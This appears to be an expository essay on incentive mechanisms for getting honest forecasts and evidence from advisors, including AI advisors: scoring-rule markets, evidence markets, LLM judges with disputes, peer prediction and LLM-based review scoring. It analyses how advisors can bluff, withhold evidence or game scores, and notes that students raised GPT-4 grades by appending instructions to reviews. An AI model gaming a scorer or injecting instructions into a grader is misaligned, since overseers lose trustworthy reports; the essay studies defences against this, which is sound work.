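An advisor that can trade only once does best by moving the forecast to its true belief, as with any proper scoring rule. If it can trade several times, it must also consider what the others will learn from its first trade. Whether it earns more by trading early depends on how the advisors' evidence combines.

Suppose two inspectors examine the same weld. Each is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the market on whether the weld is sound starts at 0.5. Now compare a market on a bridge that will open on time only if the steel arrives and a crane is free. Each has an independent chance of 0.5, so this market starts at 0.25. One advisor knows about the steel, and another knows about the crane. With b at 100 and honest trading, the average payments are:

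| Evidence | Payment for trading first | Payment for trading second |
|---|---|---|
| Two inspections of one weld | 19.3 | 12.6 |
| Steel and crane | 21.6 | 34.7 |

Each inspector wants to trade before the other. But the steel advisor would rather wait until the crane advisor has traded, because news about the steel is worth more once the question about the crane is settled.

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues proved in *Gaming Prediction Markets* (2010) that this pattern holds generally under the logarithmic rule. When advisors' evidence is independent given the outcome, as with the inspectors, honest and immediate trading is an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium if every possible observation changes the forecast and no two change it in the same way. In another of their examples, a batch of products is made from either good or bad materials. Each buyer sees whether their own product breaks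 in the first month, and those breakages are independent given the quality of the materials.

When the pieces of evidence are independent of each other from the start, like the steel and the crane, honest trading is generally not an equilibrium if anyone trades more than once, because an advisor may do better by misleading the others.

Suppose the steel advisor trades first and third, the crane advisor trades second, and the steel advisor knows that the steel will not arrive. Honest trading moves the forecast from 0.25 to 0 and earns 28.8. The steel advisor can instead bluff by moving the forecast to 0.5, as if the steel were coming, and lose 40.5 on that trade. Half the time, the crane advisor knows that there is no crane and sets the forecast to 0, so the steel advisor can earn nothing on the third trade. The other half of the time, there is a crane and the crane advisor raises the forecast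 further. The steel advisor can then earn a large payment by moving it back to 0.

If the crane advisor fully believed the bluff, it would raise the forecast to 1, and the steel advisor would earn an unlimited amount by correcting it. So the crane advisor cannot believe every such trade. In equilibrium it raises the forecast only to 0.75, and the steel advisor earns 138.6 by correcting it. Bluffing then earns an expected −40.5 + 138.6/2, or 28.8, the same as trading honestly. A steel advisor with bad news bluffs one time in three. Chen and colleagues derived this result for two coin flips, in a simplified game where the first trader can only bet honestly or pretend to have seen heads.

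The final forecast is still right, because everyone trades honestly at their last chance, but earlier prices can be misleading. An engineer who saw a price of 0.5 after the first trade should put the probability at only 0.375.

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) extended the analysis to evidence of any structure. The two inspections are substitutes, as defined earlier, and the steel and the crane are complements. The strong form of each definition requires substitutes to lose value and complements to gain it as more becomes known, even when an advisor reveals only part of its evidence or a less precise version of it.

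If the evidence is strongly substitutable, advisors rush to trade in every equilibrium. If it is strongly complementary, they wait as long as they can. Chen and Waggoner also proved the converses. For example, if the evidence is not strongly substitutable, then under some order of trading, it is not an equilibrium for advisors to trade honestly right away. The theorems assume that different evidence leads to different forecasts, so that advisors can work out from a price what the others know. This assumption excludes the earlier case of two coin tosses that may or may not match, where honest forecasts reveal nothing.

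The same reasoning applies when people publish information instead of betting on it. Chen and Waggoner discuss a model of question-and-answer forums in which the asker picks as the winner the first answer that brings the total value of the posted information above a random threshold. Each participant's chance of winning is proportional to the value their information adds. People post early if their information is a substitute for what others have, and wait for others to post if it is a complement, so requiring documents would not by itself stop an advisor from delaying.

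According to Chen and Waggoner, the engineer generally can't turn her advisors' evidence into substitutes by choosing a particular scoring rule, although the choice of rule does make a difference. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, studied advisors whose evidence follows a bell curve. These advisors trade promptly and honestly under the logarithmic rule as long as their evidence is not too strongly correlated. If they can forecast repeatedly, they never do so under quadratic rules such as the Brier score.

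Ban also gives an example in which an expert is tempted to delay even though their evidence is of the same kind as everyone else's. Each reading of an unknown quantity is too high or too low by the same unknown amount, with equal chances, so anyone who sees one high and one low reading can average them to get the exact answer. An expert gets a reading on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. If the expert reveals the first reading at once, there is a 50% chance that the public will know the answer on Monday. If the expert stays silent, they have a 75% chance of being the one to announce the answer on Tuesday.

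One remedy is to pay less for later trades. Chen and colleagues multiply the payment for each successive trade by another factor of δ, a number below 1. If its second trade pays half as much, the steel advisor bluffs one time in fifteen instead of one in three. Chen and colleagues proved that when two advisors take turns, the forecast converges exponentially fast to what their pooled evidence implies, although some bluffing may remain. Ban's version weights each forecast's score by when the forecast was made. Under mild conditions, reporting honestly and promptly is then an equilibrium, unless the outcome and one advisor's evidence together determine the other's evidence, as in the Sunday example. Discounting payments as Chen and colleagues do also reduces the reward for evidence that nobody could have found earlier.

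Even when all this works, the engineer gets only a number, and an advisor can collect its payment without ever mentioning the failed weld.

### Lowering the liquidity as evidence comes in

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, add a payment for evidence to Hanson's rule. Advisors can submit a forecast, evidence or both. The market scores the quality of all the evidence it has received, and the liquidity parameter falls as that quality rises. An advisor that changes the forecast from p to q while its evidence lowers the parameter from b to b′ receives

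b′ ln q − b ln p,

where p and q are the probabilities given to the outcome that occurs. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so multiplying by a smaller number brings the advisor's score closer to zero. An advisor that lowers the parameter therefore gains whatever the outcome, except in the extreme case where its forecast gave that outcome a probability of 1.

Suppose the market stands at 0.5, an advisor believes 0.8, and its documents lower the liquidity parameter from 100 to 80.

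| What the advisor submits | Payment if on time | Payment if late | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 47.0 | −91.6 | 19.3 |
| Forecast and evidence | 51.5 | −59.4 | 29.3 |
| Gain from adding the evidence | 4.5 | 32.2 | 10.0 |

Hossain and colleagues proved that the expected payment always splits this way. The forecast part is b times the relative entropy, which measures how much better q is expected to score than p when q is the true belief. Here that is 100 × 0.193 = 19.3. The evidence part is the fall in the liquidity parameter times the entropy of the advisor's forecast, which measures the remaining uncertainty. Here that is 20 × 0.500 = 10.0. Most of the evidence payment comes when the bridge is late, so submitting documents also partly insures the advisor against a wrong forecast.

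The engineer's maximum loss is still the initial liquidity parameter times ln n, or 69.3 for a two-outcome market that starts with a parameter of 100 and a forecast of 0.5. But the evidence payments come out of that same amount, and after the parameter falls to 80, the next advisor earns 20% less for any given improvement in the forecast. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an overseer might reasonably pay less once some key information is public.

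An advisor that wants to avoid risk can submit evidence and leave the forecast unchanged. With the forecast at 0.5, lowering the parameter from 100 to 80 earns 13.9 whether or not the bridge opens on time. This could fix a weakness of the deliberation mechanism, which pays nothing for the steel date and the failed weld when they cancel out. Here the advisor could earn money for both documents, provided the quality measure gives them credit.

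The rule pays least for disclosure when one document settles the question, even though that is often the document the engineer most needs to see. Suppose an advisor finds a letter showing that the steel supplier has gone bankrupt, and its belief falls from 0.5 to 0.01. It expects to earn 63.7 from changing the forecast but only another 1.1 from attaching the letter, because almost no uncertainty remains. Even if the letter lowered the parameter from 100 to 40, disclosure would add only 3.4.

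Hossain and colleagues also describe a version in which advisors buy and sell shares, as on commercial prediction markets. Each share pays 1 if its outcome occurs, and prices depend on how many shares the market has sold. Risk-neutral advisors who trade until the price matches their belief have the same expected payments as under the scoring rule.

The two versions differ when an advisor submits evidence and buys nothing, because in the share market the evidence alone changes the price. Suppose earlier purchases have brought the price of an on-time opening to 0.80 with the parameter at 100. If new evidence lowers the parameter to 80, the price rises to 0.85. The price rises whatever the evidence is about, so even a report of a failed weld would briefly make an on-time opening look more likely. Someone would then have an incentive to sell, but an engineer who checks the price before anyone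 sells could be misled. The scoring-rule version would serve her better because its forecast changes only when an advisor changes it.

### Settling a question with no outcome

The engineer can wait to see whether the bridge opens by 1 June. Hossain and colleagues also want markets on questions that no event will settle, such as which of two language models is better at a task. These markets close after receiving a set number of pieces of evidence, which they use to decide the winner.

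In the main example, each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports a model if the model answers correctly. Each model's score is the fraction of the evidence that supports it. The market then picks the winner at random with softmax probabilities, proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is called the temperature. The model with the higher score almost always wins when the temperature is low, but the draw approaches a coin toss as the temperature rises.

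The randomness is there because advisors now influence the result they are betting on. An advisor that has bet on the first model could leave out questions that the model gets wrong. Hossain and colleagues proved a limit on how much this can help. If an advisor holds a fraction w of all the evidence the market will use, withholding some of it changes the advisor's probabilities for the winner by a total of at most w/τ across all the models. A higher temperature τ makes withholding less useful but the result less informative.

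For example, suppose one advisor holds 50 of the 1,000 test questions:

| Temperature | Limit on the total change from withholding | Chance that a model with 70% right beats one with 50% | Chance that a model with 100% right beats one with 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 88% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 60% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 55% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 51% | 55% |

A limit on payments requires even more randomness. Their proof gives a formula for the most an advisor could gain by withholding evidence. With an initial liquidity parameter of 100 and the same 50 questions, keeping that gain below 1 requires a temperature of about 21. A model that got every question right would then have a 51% chance of beating one that got every question wrong. An overseer who wants the guarantee therefore has to accept a nearly random result, although the formula gives a worst case and actual gains from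 withholding may be much smaller.

Hossain and colleagues reply that the overseer doesn't need to care who wins the draw. If advisors have submitted all their evidence, she can check which model did better on the test questions. That is reasonable, but it means she is in effect paying for a set of test questions. The forecasts are of little use to her because they predict a draw that is random by design.

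The necessary temperature also depends on the largest share of the evidence that any one advisor holds. That share may be tiny when there are many small contributors. But an AI advisor that has read all 9,000 pages of the contractor's files could hold nearly all the evidence, so its share would be close to 1 instead of 0.05. The temperature would then have to be about twenty times as high to keep the same limit on belief changes.

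The method suits test questions better than project documents. It counts every item equally, so three optimistic emails from a site manager would outweigh one failed inspection. For the bridge, the engineer should wait for the outcome.

### Advisors that come back, and evidence that costs something

Hossain and colleagues proved that when an outcome settles the market, an advisor who is not already certain does strictly best by submitting all the evidence along with an honest forecast. The proof covers only the payment for one submission and leaves out what an advisor might earn by returning later, which was the source of the trouble in Hanson's original market.

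The steel and crane example shows how much the evidence payment helps. Suppose again that the steel advisor can trade before and after the crane advisor, and that each has one document to submit. If the steel advisor trades and discloses at once, it expects 21.6 for its forecast plus a payment for its document. If it waits until the crane advisor has traded and disclosed, it earns more for its forecast but nothing for its document, because no uncertainty remains by then.

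| Fall in the liquidity parameter for each document | Expected payment for disclosing at once | Expected payment for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6 | 34.7 |
| 10 | 25.0 | 31.2 |
| 20 | 28.5 | 27.7 |

Waiting earns the advisor more unless each document lowers the parameter by at least about 19, so in this case only a large payment for evidence can remove the incentive to delay. The comparison covers only these two plans, and an advisor might find a better one, such as trading on a bluff and holding back its document. But the bluff would probably be less convincing in this market, because other advisors would wonder why no document came with it.

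The engineer could try to limit each advisor to one trade. Ban describes a rule that pays an advisor the lowest of the scores its forecasts earn, so a second forecast can never raise its pay. But an advisor would then wait for the best moment to trade and withhold anything it learned afterwards.

The theorem also assumes that evidence is free. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the cost of acquiring evidence to later work. Finding and disclosing evidence need separate treatment because the market rewards them differently. An advisor that expects to move the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 has a reason to spend up to 19.3 on research, even if it never discloses what it finds. Disclosure adds only 10.0 to its reward, so if preparing the documents costs 12, the advisor will do the research and change the forecast without disclosing the documents.

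The deliberation mechanism is stricter, since an advisor that sends only a number earns nothing. Hossain and colleagues allowed forecasts without evidence so that people with good judgement but no new documents could still take part. This flexibility is a drawback for an overseer who mainly wants to see the evidence, because in the example an advisor can get about two thirds of the expected payment without disclosing any.

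### Measuring the quality of evidence

Paying for evidence requires a numerical measure of its quality. Whoever runs the market chooses the measure, but the theorems require that adding evidence to a set never lowers the set's quality. Hossain and colleagues suggest a measure for each kind of settlement.

To compare language models, they score each question by dividing the number of models that get it wrong by the number that get it right. Among five models, a question that only one can answer scores 4, and a question that four can answer scores 0.25. A question that all or none can answer scores zero. The total is the sum of these scores, so adding a question never lowers it. The measure favours oddities, since a question that only the weakest model happens to get right earns the top score.

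They propose a judge model for a market that waits for an outcome. The judge is a language model that reads the evidence and gives its own forecast. It makes one forecast from the evidence already in the market and another after reading a new submission. The market measures the submission's quality as the relative entropy between the two forecasts, in nats, and keeps a running total. If a document is irrelevant or repeats something already submitted, a competent judge should not change its forecast, and the document earns nothing.

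This measure fails when pieces of evidence conflict. Hossain and colleagues do not work through such a case, but the numbers follow from their formula. Suppose an advisor holds a confirmed crane booking, which would move the judge's forecast from 0.5 to 0.8, and a failed weld inspection, which would move it back to 0.5. Suppose also that the first 0.19 nats of quality lower the liquidity parameter by 20, that further quality lowers it in proportion, and that the advisor leaves the market's forecast at 0.5.

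| What the advisor submits | Judge's forecasts | Quality (nats) | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both documents at once | 0.5, then 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The crane booking alone | 0.5, then 0.8 | 0.19 | 13.9 |
| The crane booking, then the failed weld | 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.5 | 0.42 | 29.9 |

An advisor limited to one submission earns 13.9 by hiding the failed weld and nothing by disclosing it. Adding a document lowers the measured quality from 0.19 to zero, which breaks the condition the theorem requires. The proof that full disclosure is best therefore does not apply to the measure Hossain and colleagues propose for these markets.

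Advisors that can make several submissions have the opposite incentive, to split up their evidence. An advisor with ten such pairs of documents could alternate between good news and bad and collect about 4.2 nats of credit, even though the judge's estimate ends up where it started. The engineer's total loss would still be limited, but this advisor would use up liquidity meant to pay for other people's evidence.

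The market could partly fix this by splitting every submission into single documents and scoring them one at a time. Disclosing the failed weld would then add 0.22 nats instead of cancelling the credit for the crane booking, so the advisor would have no reason to hide it. To stop advisors from choosing the most profitable order, the market could shuffle the documents first. But it cannot shuffle documents that arrive on different days, so a patient advisor could still choose the order by spreading them out.

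Asking for several forecasts, as already suggested for the deliberation mechanism, would also stop the documents from cancelling out here. But the engineer would again have to think of the questions.

### Disputes over what counts as evidence

An advisor can also submit a forged document, an irrelevant one or a reworded copy of something already in the market. Hossain and colleagues considered letting other advisors vote on submissions, with peer prediction to keep the voters honest, but rejected the idea because the voters also trade. In a market settled by the evidence itself, a voter who has bet on a late opening would approve only documents that point to a delay. In any market, a voter who plans to trade later has a reason to reject all evidence, because each accepted document lowers the liquidity parameter, which reduces the payment for later forecasts.

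Their alternative gives the decision to a language model and lets advisors challenge it. They propose it for markets that the evidence settles, where a forged document can change the result as well as waste money. The process has five steps:

1. The model reads a submission, accepts or rejects it, and gives its reasons.
2. A limited period opens in which anyone can offer to put up money, called a stake, to dispute the decision.
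3. An auction gives the right to dispute to the highest bidder, who must write a counter-argument.
4. The model decides again, with the submission, its first decision and the counter-argument in front of it.
5. If the model changes its decision, the challenger gets the stake back and a small reward from transaction fees. Otherwise the challenger loses the stake.

Hossain and colleagues expect that only people with good reason to think the model is wrong will dispute its decisions. How sure a challenger needs to be depends on the stake and the reward. With a stake of 100 and a reward of 10, a challenger with no other interest needs to be at least 91% sure of winning. Many people with justified complaints would be less sure than that. Someone who also stands to gain 30 on an existing bet needs to be only 71% sure. So the people most willing to challenge a decision are those who have bet on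 the outcome, which is the same conflict of interest that made voting unattractive. The conflict does less damage here because challengers have to persuade the model rather than just vote.

The process also depends on the model recognising its own mistakes. The same model makes both decisions, so a forgery that fools it once may fool it again unless the challenger can point to something specific, such as an inspection number that doesn't exist. Hossain and colleagues accept that the model remains a single point of failure, and they expect better models to make fewer errors. They report no trial of the process or of the market as a whole.

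A market that stopped to check every document would be too slow to use. Hossain and colleagues therefore let trades go through immediately at the worst price the pending evidence could justify, and refund the difference once the model has finished checking. An advisor that submits no evidence never has to wait for its trade.

Disputes can remove a bad document from the market, but they can't make an advisor submit one it has left out. Only the payment rule gives the advisor a reason to disclose the failed weld.

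## Scoring reports against other advisors when no outcome will be known

The deliberation mechanism and the markets based on Hanson's rule normally pay out after 1 June, when everyone can see whether the bridge is open. Some of the engineer's questions have no such date. For example, she will build the bridge only once, so she can never observe whether a more expensive alloy would add at least ten years to its life.

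Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way around this in 2005, which they called peer prediction. It pays each advisor for how well its report predicts another advisor's report:

1. The engineer works out how the advisors' findings are related, meaning how likely one advisor is to find something when another has found it.
2. Each advisor studies the question separately and reports what it found.
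3. She picks a second advisor as the peer and converts the first advisor's report into a probability for each report the peer might make.
4. She pays the first advisor the logarithm of the probability given to the report that the peer actually made.

Suppose the alloy is equally likely to be worth it or not. Each advisor runs its own durability analysis, which comes out "high" with probability 0.8 if the alloy would add ten years and 0.3 if it would not. The analyses have independent errors. An advisor that gets "high" should put the chance that its peer also got "high" at 0.66. After "low", that chance is 0.41. If the peer is honest, the advisor's expected scores are:

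| Result of the analysis | Expected score for reporting it | Expected score for reporting the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| High | −0.64 | −0.77 |
| Low | −0.68 | −0.81 |

Honest reporting maximizes the advisor's expected payment because it leads the engineer to use the probability the advisor believes, and the logarithmic score is proper. The engineer can add a constant to make the payments positive without changing this incentive.

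The scheme works only if the engineer knows the 0.8 and the 0.3, the advisors agree with her about them, and different findings lead to different predictions about the peer. Above all, honesty is best only if the peer is honest too. Suppose both advisors always say "high". The engineer predicts each "high" with probability 0.66, so each advisor scores ln 0.66, or −0.41, while honest advisors average −0.66. An advisor that said "low" instead would score −0.89, so always saying "high" is also an equilibrium. It scores better than honesty and requires no analysis. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, and much of the later work on peer prediction tries to remove its advantage.

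### Asking advisors to predict each other's answers

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, asks each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. The engineer no longer needs to know any probabilities in advance. The score has two parts:

- an information score, ln(x/y), where x is the share of respondents who gave the same answer and y is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share
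- a prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction of the shares and falls as the prediction gets worse.

The information score is positive for answers that are more common than people predicted. An advisor whose analysis came out "high" has a reason to think "high" is more common than others expect, because some advisors got "low" and will predict fewer "high" answers.

With many advisors and the same durability analyses, 80% will answer "high" if the alloy is better, but the average prediction of that share is about 60%, so "high" scores 0.28. If the alloy is not better, 30% will answer "high" and the average prediction is 47%, so "high" scores −0.46. An advisor whose analysis came out "high" therefore expects to score 0.08 by answering "high" and −0.37 by answering "low".

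If all advisors say "high" whatever their evidence, and predict that everyone else will too, both parts of their score are zero. Honest advisors average 0.10 on the information score but lose the same amount on the prediction score, so with equal weights their total also averages zero. Halving the weight on predictions raises their average to 0.05.

The original version needs respondents who start from the same beliefs, and enough of them that no single respondent can move the averages. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes the setting as a population that shares a Bayesian view of an unknown distribution of answers. Later researchers designed versions for small groups, which would suit an engineer with three advisors better. But predicting the distribution of all the two-page reports that other advisors might write is harder than predicting the share of "high"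 answers.

### Comparing answers across many tasks

Another remedy is to give the advisors many similar questions. In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed paying two advisors according to how often they agree on the same question, minus how often their answers to different questions agree. Honest advisors in the alloy example would agree 63% of the time on the same question and 50.5% on different ones, a difference of 12.5 percentage points. If both always say "high", they agree 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing.

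A mechanism called correlated agreement extends this to questions with more than two answers. It counts a pair of answers as agreement if the two occur together more often than chance, so four stars and five stars might count. The engineer has to know which pairs those are, or learn them from many earlier reports. Like other multi-task schemes, it assumes that the tasks are alike. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) lists the standard conditions, including that advisors care only about payment and effort and cannot tell tasks apart before examining them. Twenty design decisions on one bridge probably don't meet that last condition, though twenty restaurant reviews may come close.

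Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck put these schemes into a general framework, which pays advisors according to the mutual information between their reports. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) defines a suitable measure as one that is zero when the reports are independent and never rises when an advisor garbles its findings, for instance by randomly changing some answers. An advisor paid by such a measure can't gain by garbling, whatever its peer does. The standard measure, Shannon mutual information, is 0.032 nats in the alloy example. However, no payment based on a fixed number of tasks has an expected value exactly equal to Shannon mutual information.

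Kong's determinant mechanism uses a measure that avoids this problem. In the alloy example, both advisors get "high" with probability 0.365, both get "low" with probability 0.265, and each of the two mixed results has probability 0.185. The determinant of this table is 0.365 × 0.265 − 0.185², or 0.0625. The mechanism pays in proportion to its square, and with two possible answers it needs only four tasks:

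1. Split the tasks into two pairs.
2. Score a pair +1 if both advisors said "high" on one task and both said "low" on the other.
3. Score it −1 if they disagreed on both tasks, in opposite directions, and 0 in every other case.
4. Multiply the two scores and pay both advisors the result.

Honest advisors expect a payment of 0.125² ≈ 0.016. If one of them randomly changes half of its "high" answers to "low", the expected payment falls to a quarter of that. If both always say "high", every pair scores 0. The engineer doesn't need to know any of the probabilities.

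Aznag and colleagues proved that with two possible answers, at least four tasks are needed, because with three or fewer only a payment of zero meets the conditions. They also proved that with four or five tasks, the determinant is the only measure that works. In *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, Kong (2026) proved that n possible answers require 2n tasks, so five-star ratings need ten. If one advisor gives star ratings and the other says only yes or no, the expected payment to the advisor giving star ratings must be zero.

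If an advisor's report named the most important of 1,000 documents, the determinant mechanism would need 2,000 comparable tasks, which is discouraging for an overseer who wants evidence. Kong also describes a payment that needs only four tasks however many answers there are, but it protects only against advisors that relabel their answers or ignore what they found. None of these measures can stop an advisor from consistently swapping "high" and "low", because its reports would carry the same information and earn the same payment, even though the engineer would read them backwards.

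### Letting the last report stand in for the truth

A single peer may know no more than the advisor it is supposed to check. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, instead score advisors against someone who has seen much more. Their market resembles Hanson's, but its own last forecast replaces the outcome:

1. Advisors arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and post their own.
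2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The last k advisors receive a flat fee.
4. Every earlier advisor that changed the forecast from p to q receives r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), where r is the last forecast.

Hanson's rule would pay this amount on average if the event had probability r. An advisor that moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.167 if the last forecast is 0.8 and loses 0.172 if it is 0.4.

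The last advisor can stand in for the truth because a rational advisor's current belief is also its best guess of what a better-informed, honest advisor will believe later. If an advisor gives a claim a probability of 0.7, the last advisor's probability may turn out higher or lower. But if the earlier advisor expected it to be higher on average, it should already have raised its own. So an advisor scored against the last one has a reason to report 0.7.

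This method can fail because the better-informed person has also read the advisor's report and may have been misled by it. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the forecast starts at 0.5. The first advisor's evidence moves it to either 0.49 or 0.99, and the second and last advisor has almost no evidence of its own. Suppose the first advisor's evidence supports 0.49. Before subtracting the previous forecast's score, the first advisor scores −0.693 if it reports 0.49. If it reports 0.99, the second advisor believes it and also reports about 0.99, which raises the first advisor's score to −0.055.

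One false report has little effect on the last forecast if many other advisors contribute evidence in between. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that this effect shrinks exponentially with the number of later advisors, and that with enough of them, honesty is strictly best when the others are honest. Their formula requires at least 12 later advisors when advisors hold the durability analyses above, so the last 12 would get the flat fee.

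If advisors knew the closing time, the last 12 could collect the fee without doing any work. Closing at random keeps advisors from knowing that they are among those 12. If the engineer wants an average of 20 scored advisors, she sets the chance of closing after each forecast at 1/32. Each advisor then has a 68% chance that its pay will depend on its forecast.

Repeating one empty forecast is still an equilibrium, but it pays zero to everyone except the first advisor, because the others never change the forecast. Scoring everyone against a single last forecast also matters, because if each advisor were scored against someone a fixed even number of steps later, advisors could alternate between 0 and 1 and collect unlimited payments.

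The market works under nearly the same conditions as Hanson's. The advisors' evidence must be independent given the truth, like the two inspections of one weld, and each advisor must bring a minimum amount of new information. Finding a dozen extra advisors with independent evidence for each question could be expensive. Srinivasan and colleagues report no test of the market and call testing it the most important next step.

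Karger and colleagues had earlier tested a related idea, reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what another group will say. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes their trial with 1,284 participants and ten forecasting tasks. Participants who were told they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of proven experts were significantly more accurate than those with no reward for accuracy. This supports using well-informed people as a stand-in for the truth. But the experts were scored against real outcomes, so the trial did not test a system in which everyone's pay depends only on other people's reports.

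Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this general kind and found only limited and mostly weak evidence that they make people more truthful. One reason is that people rarely understand how the payments work. That may matter less for AI advisors, since developers can use the payment as a training reward. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) does this with peer prediction, and *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* does it with the truth serum.

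### From ratings to written reports

All the schemes so far collect a rating or a probability. But the engineer wants pages, dates and arguments, and there is no list of every report an advisor could write. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the original peer prediction rule and gets the probabilities it needs from a language model. Given one reviewer's report, the model assigns a probability to the text of another's. The first reviewer's score is the logarithm of that probability.

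Two reports can be similar in style but share no findings, so a language model first rewrites each one as a plain list of judgements. A second version of the mechanism also gives the predicting model a summary of the item under review, such as a paper's abstract, so a reviewer who only paraphrases the abstract adds nothing to the prediction. Lu and colleagues proved that careful, honest reviewing is an approximate equilibrium if the model's probabilities are close enough to the true ones, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

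They tested the scoring on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020, and on Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. When they swapped a review for one of a different paper or restaurant, or deleted every other sentence, the average score fell. Deleting every other judgement also lowered the average, though one version of the scoring was poor at detecting this in Yelp reviews. This last result is probably the most encouraging for the engineer, because it suggests that an advisor that leaves out half of its findings would lose money.

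They also replaced human reviews of papers with reviews by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The human reviews scored higher on average, but individual scores were noisy. Assuming that the differences follow a bell curve, which they roughly did, the means and standard deviations imply the following:

| Human review compared with | Human scores higher, no synopsis | Human scores higher, with the abstract as synopsis |
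|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 review | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-4 review | 56% | 64% |

The synopsis helped, but a score that ranks the supposedly better review higher only 64% of the time is too noisy to judge a single report. Lu and colleagues also assumed that human reviews were better than GPT-4's. Models have improved so much since then that if an AI review scored lower today, the score might be wrong. Lu and colleagues did not test the score on reviewers who were trying to game it.

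If the engineer has a trusted report to compare with, she doesn't need a peer. *ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) develops this approach for courses in which students and an instructor review the same homework. A language model condenses the instructor's reviews of one assignment into a list of points, such as whether the proof's base case is correct. For each point, it then marks whether each review agrees, disagrees or doesn't mention it, and a proper scoring rule compares the marks for the student's review with those for the instructor's.

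Unexpected findings earn more. In one of the scoring rules, leaving a point out earns 0.5. If the instructor agrees with a point for only 20% of submissions, a student who correctly agrees earns 1, and one who correctly disagrees earns 0.625. A student who hasn't read the homework can't score higher on average than by saying "I don't know", even if the language model makes mistakes the student could try to exploit.

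Wu and Hartline ranked students in three classes by their average scores. The most consistent of their four scoring rules had correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 with the instructor's ranking of the students' reviews, and 0.59 to 0.65 with overall course grades. The instructor's scores for the reviews had correlations of 0.47 to 0.55 with the grades. The classes had 23, 24 and 12 students, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Scores requested directly from GPT-4 matched the instructor better in two of the three classes, but students could raise such a score by adding instructions to the model at the end of a review.

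A scoring rule can be proper and still give weight to the wrong things. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the payment for each point to bring the total as close as possible to the instructor's score while keeping the rule proper. On a ten-point scale, the mean squared error was 1.7, compared with 3.7 for giving every review the same average score and 9.5 for one of the original ElicitationGPT rules. The correlation with the instructor's scores rose from 0.29 to 0.72. There were only about 23 student reviews per assignment, and the method can adjust up to six numbers for every point, so an overseer would want to check the fit on reviews that weren't used to produce it.

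Both methods take their list of points from the reference reviews. If a trusted expert reads the bridge files and misses the failed weld, an advisor that finds it earns nothing for reporting it, because the weld isn't on the list. The methods are good for checking whether an advisor found what the expert already knows, but the engineer rarely hires an advisor for that purpose.

### Evidence that only one advisor holds

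Lehmann gives a simple example of the same problem. Two people label a picture and earn a reward if their labels match. One of them recognises an Iberian lynx but writes "lynx" because the other is unlikely to know the species.

Peer prediction does better than simple matching here, because the two reports needn't be identical. A report of "Iberian lynx" predicts the other person's "lynx" as well as a report of "lynx" does, but no better. The expert therefore earns nothing for the extra detail and will leave it out if it takes any effort.

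The advisors' durability analyses were private too, but peer prediction still gave each advisor a reason to report its result honestly, because both results depended on how good the alloy was. Suppose only one advisor has the supplier's corrosion tests. The tests are also evidence about the alloy, and therefore about what the other advisors will find. If they went badly, the advisor can earn money by reporting that, but it earns no more by attaching the tests themselves. The deliberation mechanism had the same bare number problem, except that it scored reports against the outcome instead of a peer's report.

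An advisor gains nothing by revealing evidence unrelated to anything its peers report. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that when an advisor's evidence is independent of what its score depends on, a constant report does at least as well as an honest one.

Surface features can earn an advisor more than real findings. Suppose the engineer asks for written reports on the bridge files. The cover letter says that the project is two weeks behind, and half of all reports on such projects mention a delay. If one advisor mentions the delay, the predicted chance that its peer will too rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because both have read the letter. The failed weld is on page 4,112, and mentioning it raises the predicted chance that the peer will too from 0.01 to only 0.05.

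| What the advisor mentions | Expected gain in score (nats) | Expected gain if the scoring model has read the cover letter |
|---|---|---|
| The two-week delay | 0.368 | 0 |
| The failed weld | 0.041 | 0.041 |

Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown made the general version of this objection in 2016, using the example of students who grade each other's work. Judging an essay properly takes effort, but anyone can see its length or spelling. If all the students grade by the same easily seen feature, their grades agree with little work, and under many peer prediction schemes no student would do better by grading carefully. Scoring students across many essays doesn't solve the problem, because these grades still vary from essay to essay, as honest grades would.

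The usual remedy is to give the scoring model a synopsis containing the easy observations, so that advisors are rewarded only for what their reports add to it. Kong and Schoenebeck had proposed asking for the easy observation separately, and Lu, Xu and colleagues adapted the idea to text. In the bridge example, giving the scoring model the cover letter removes the reward for mentioning the delay. However, the engineer has to guess which easy observations the advisors might use, and removing them doesn't raise the reward for reporting the weld. If the effort of writing up the weld outweighs that reward, which is 0.041 times whatever she pays per nat, the advisor will still leave it out.

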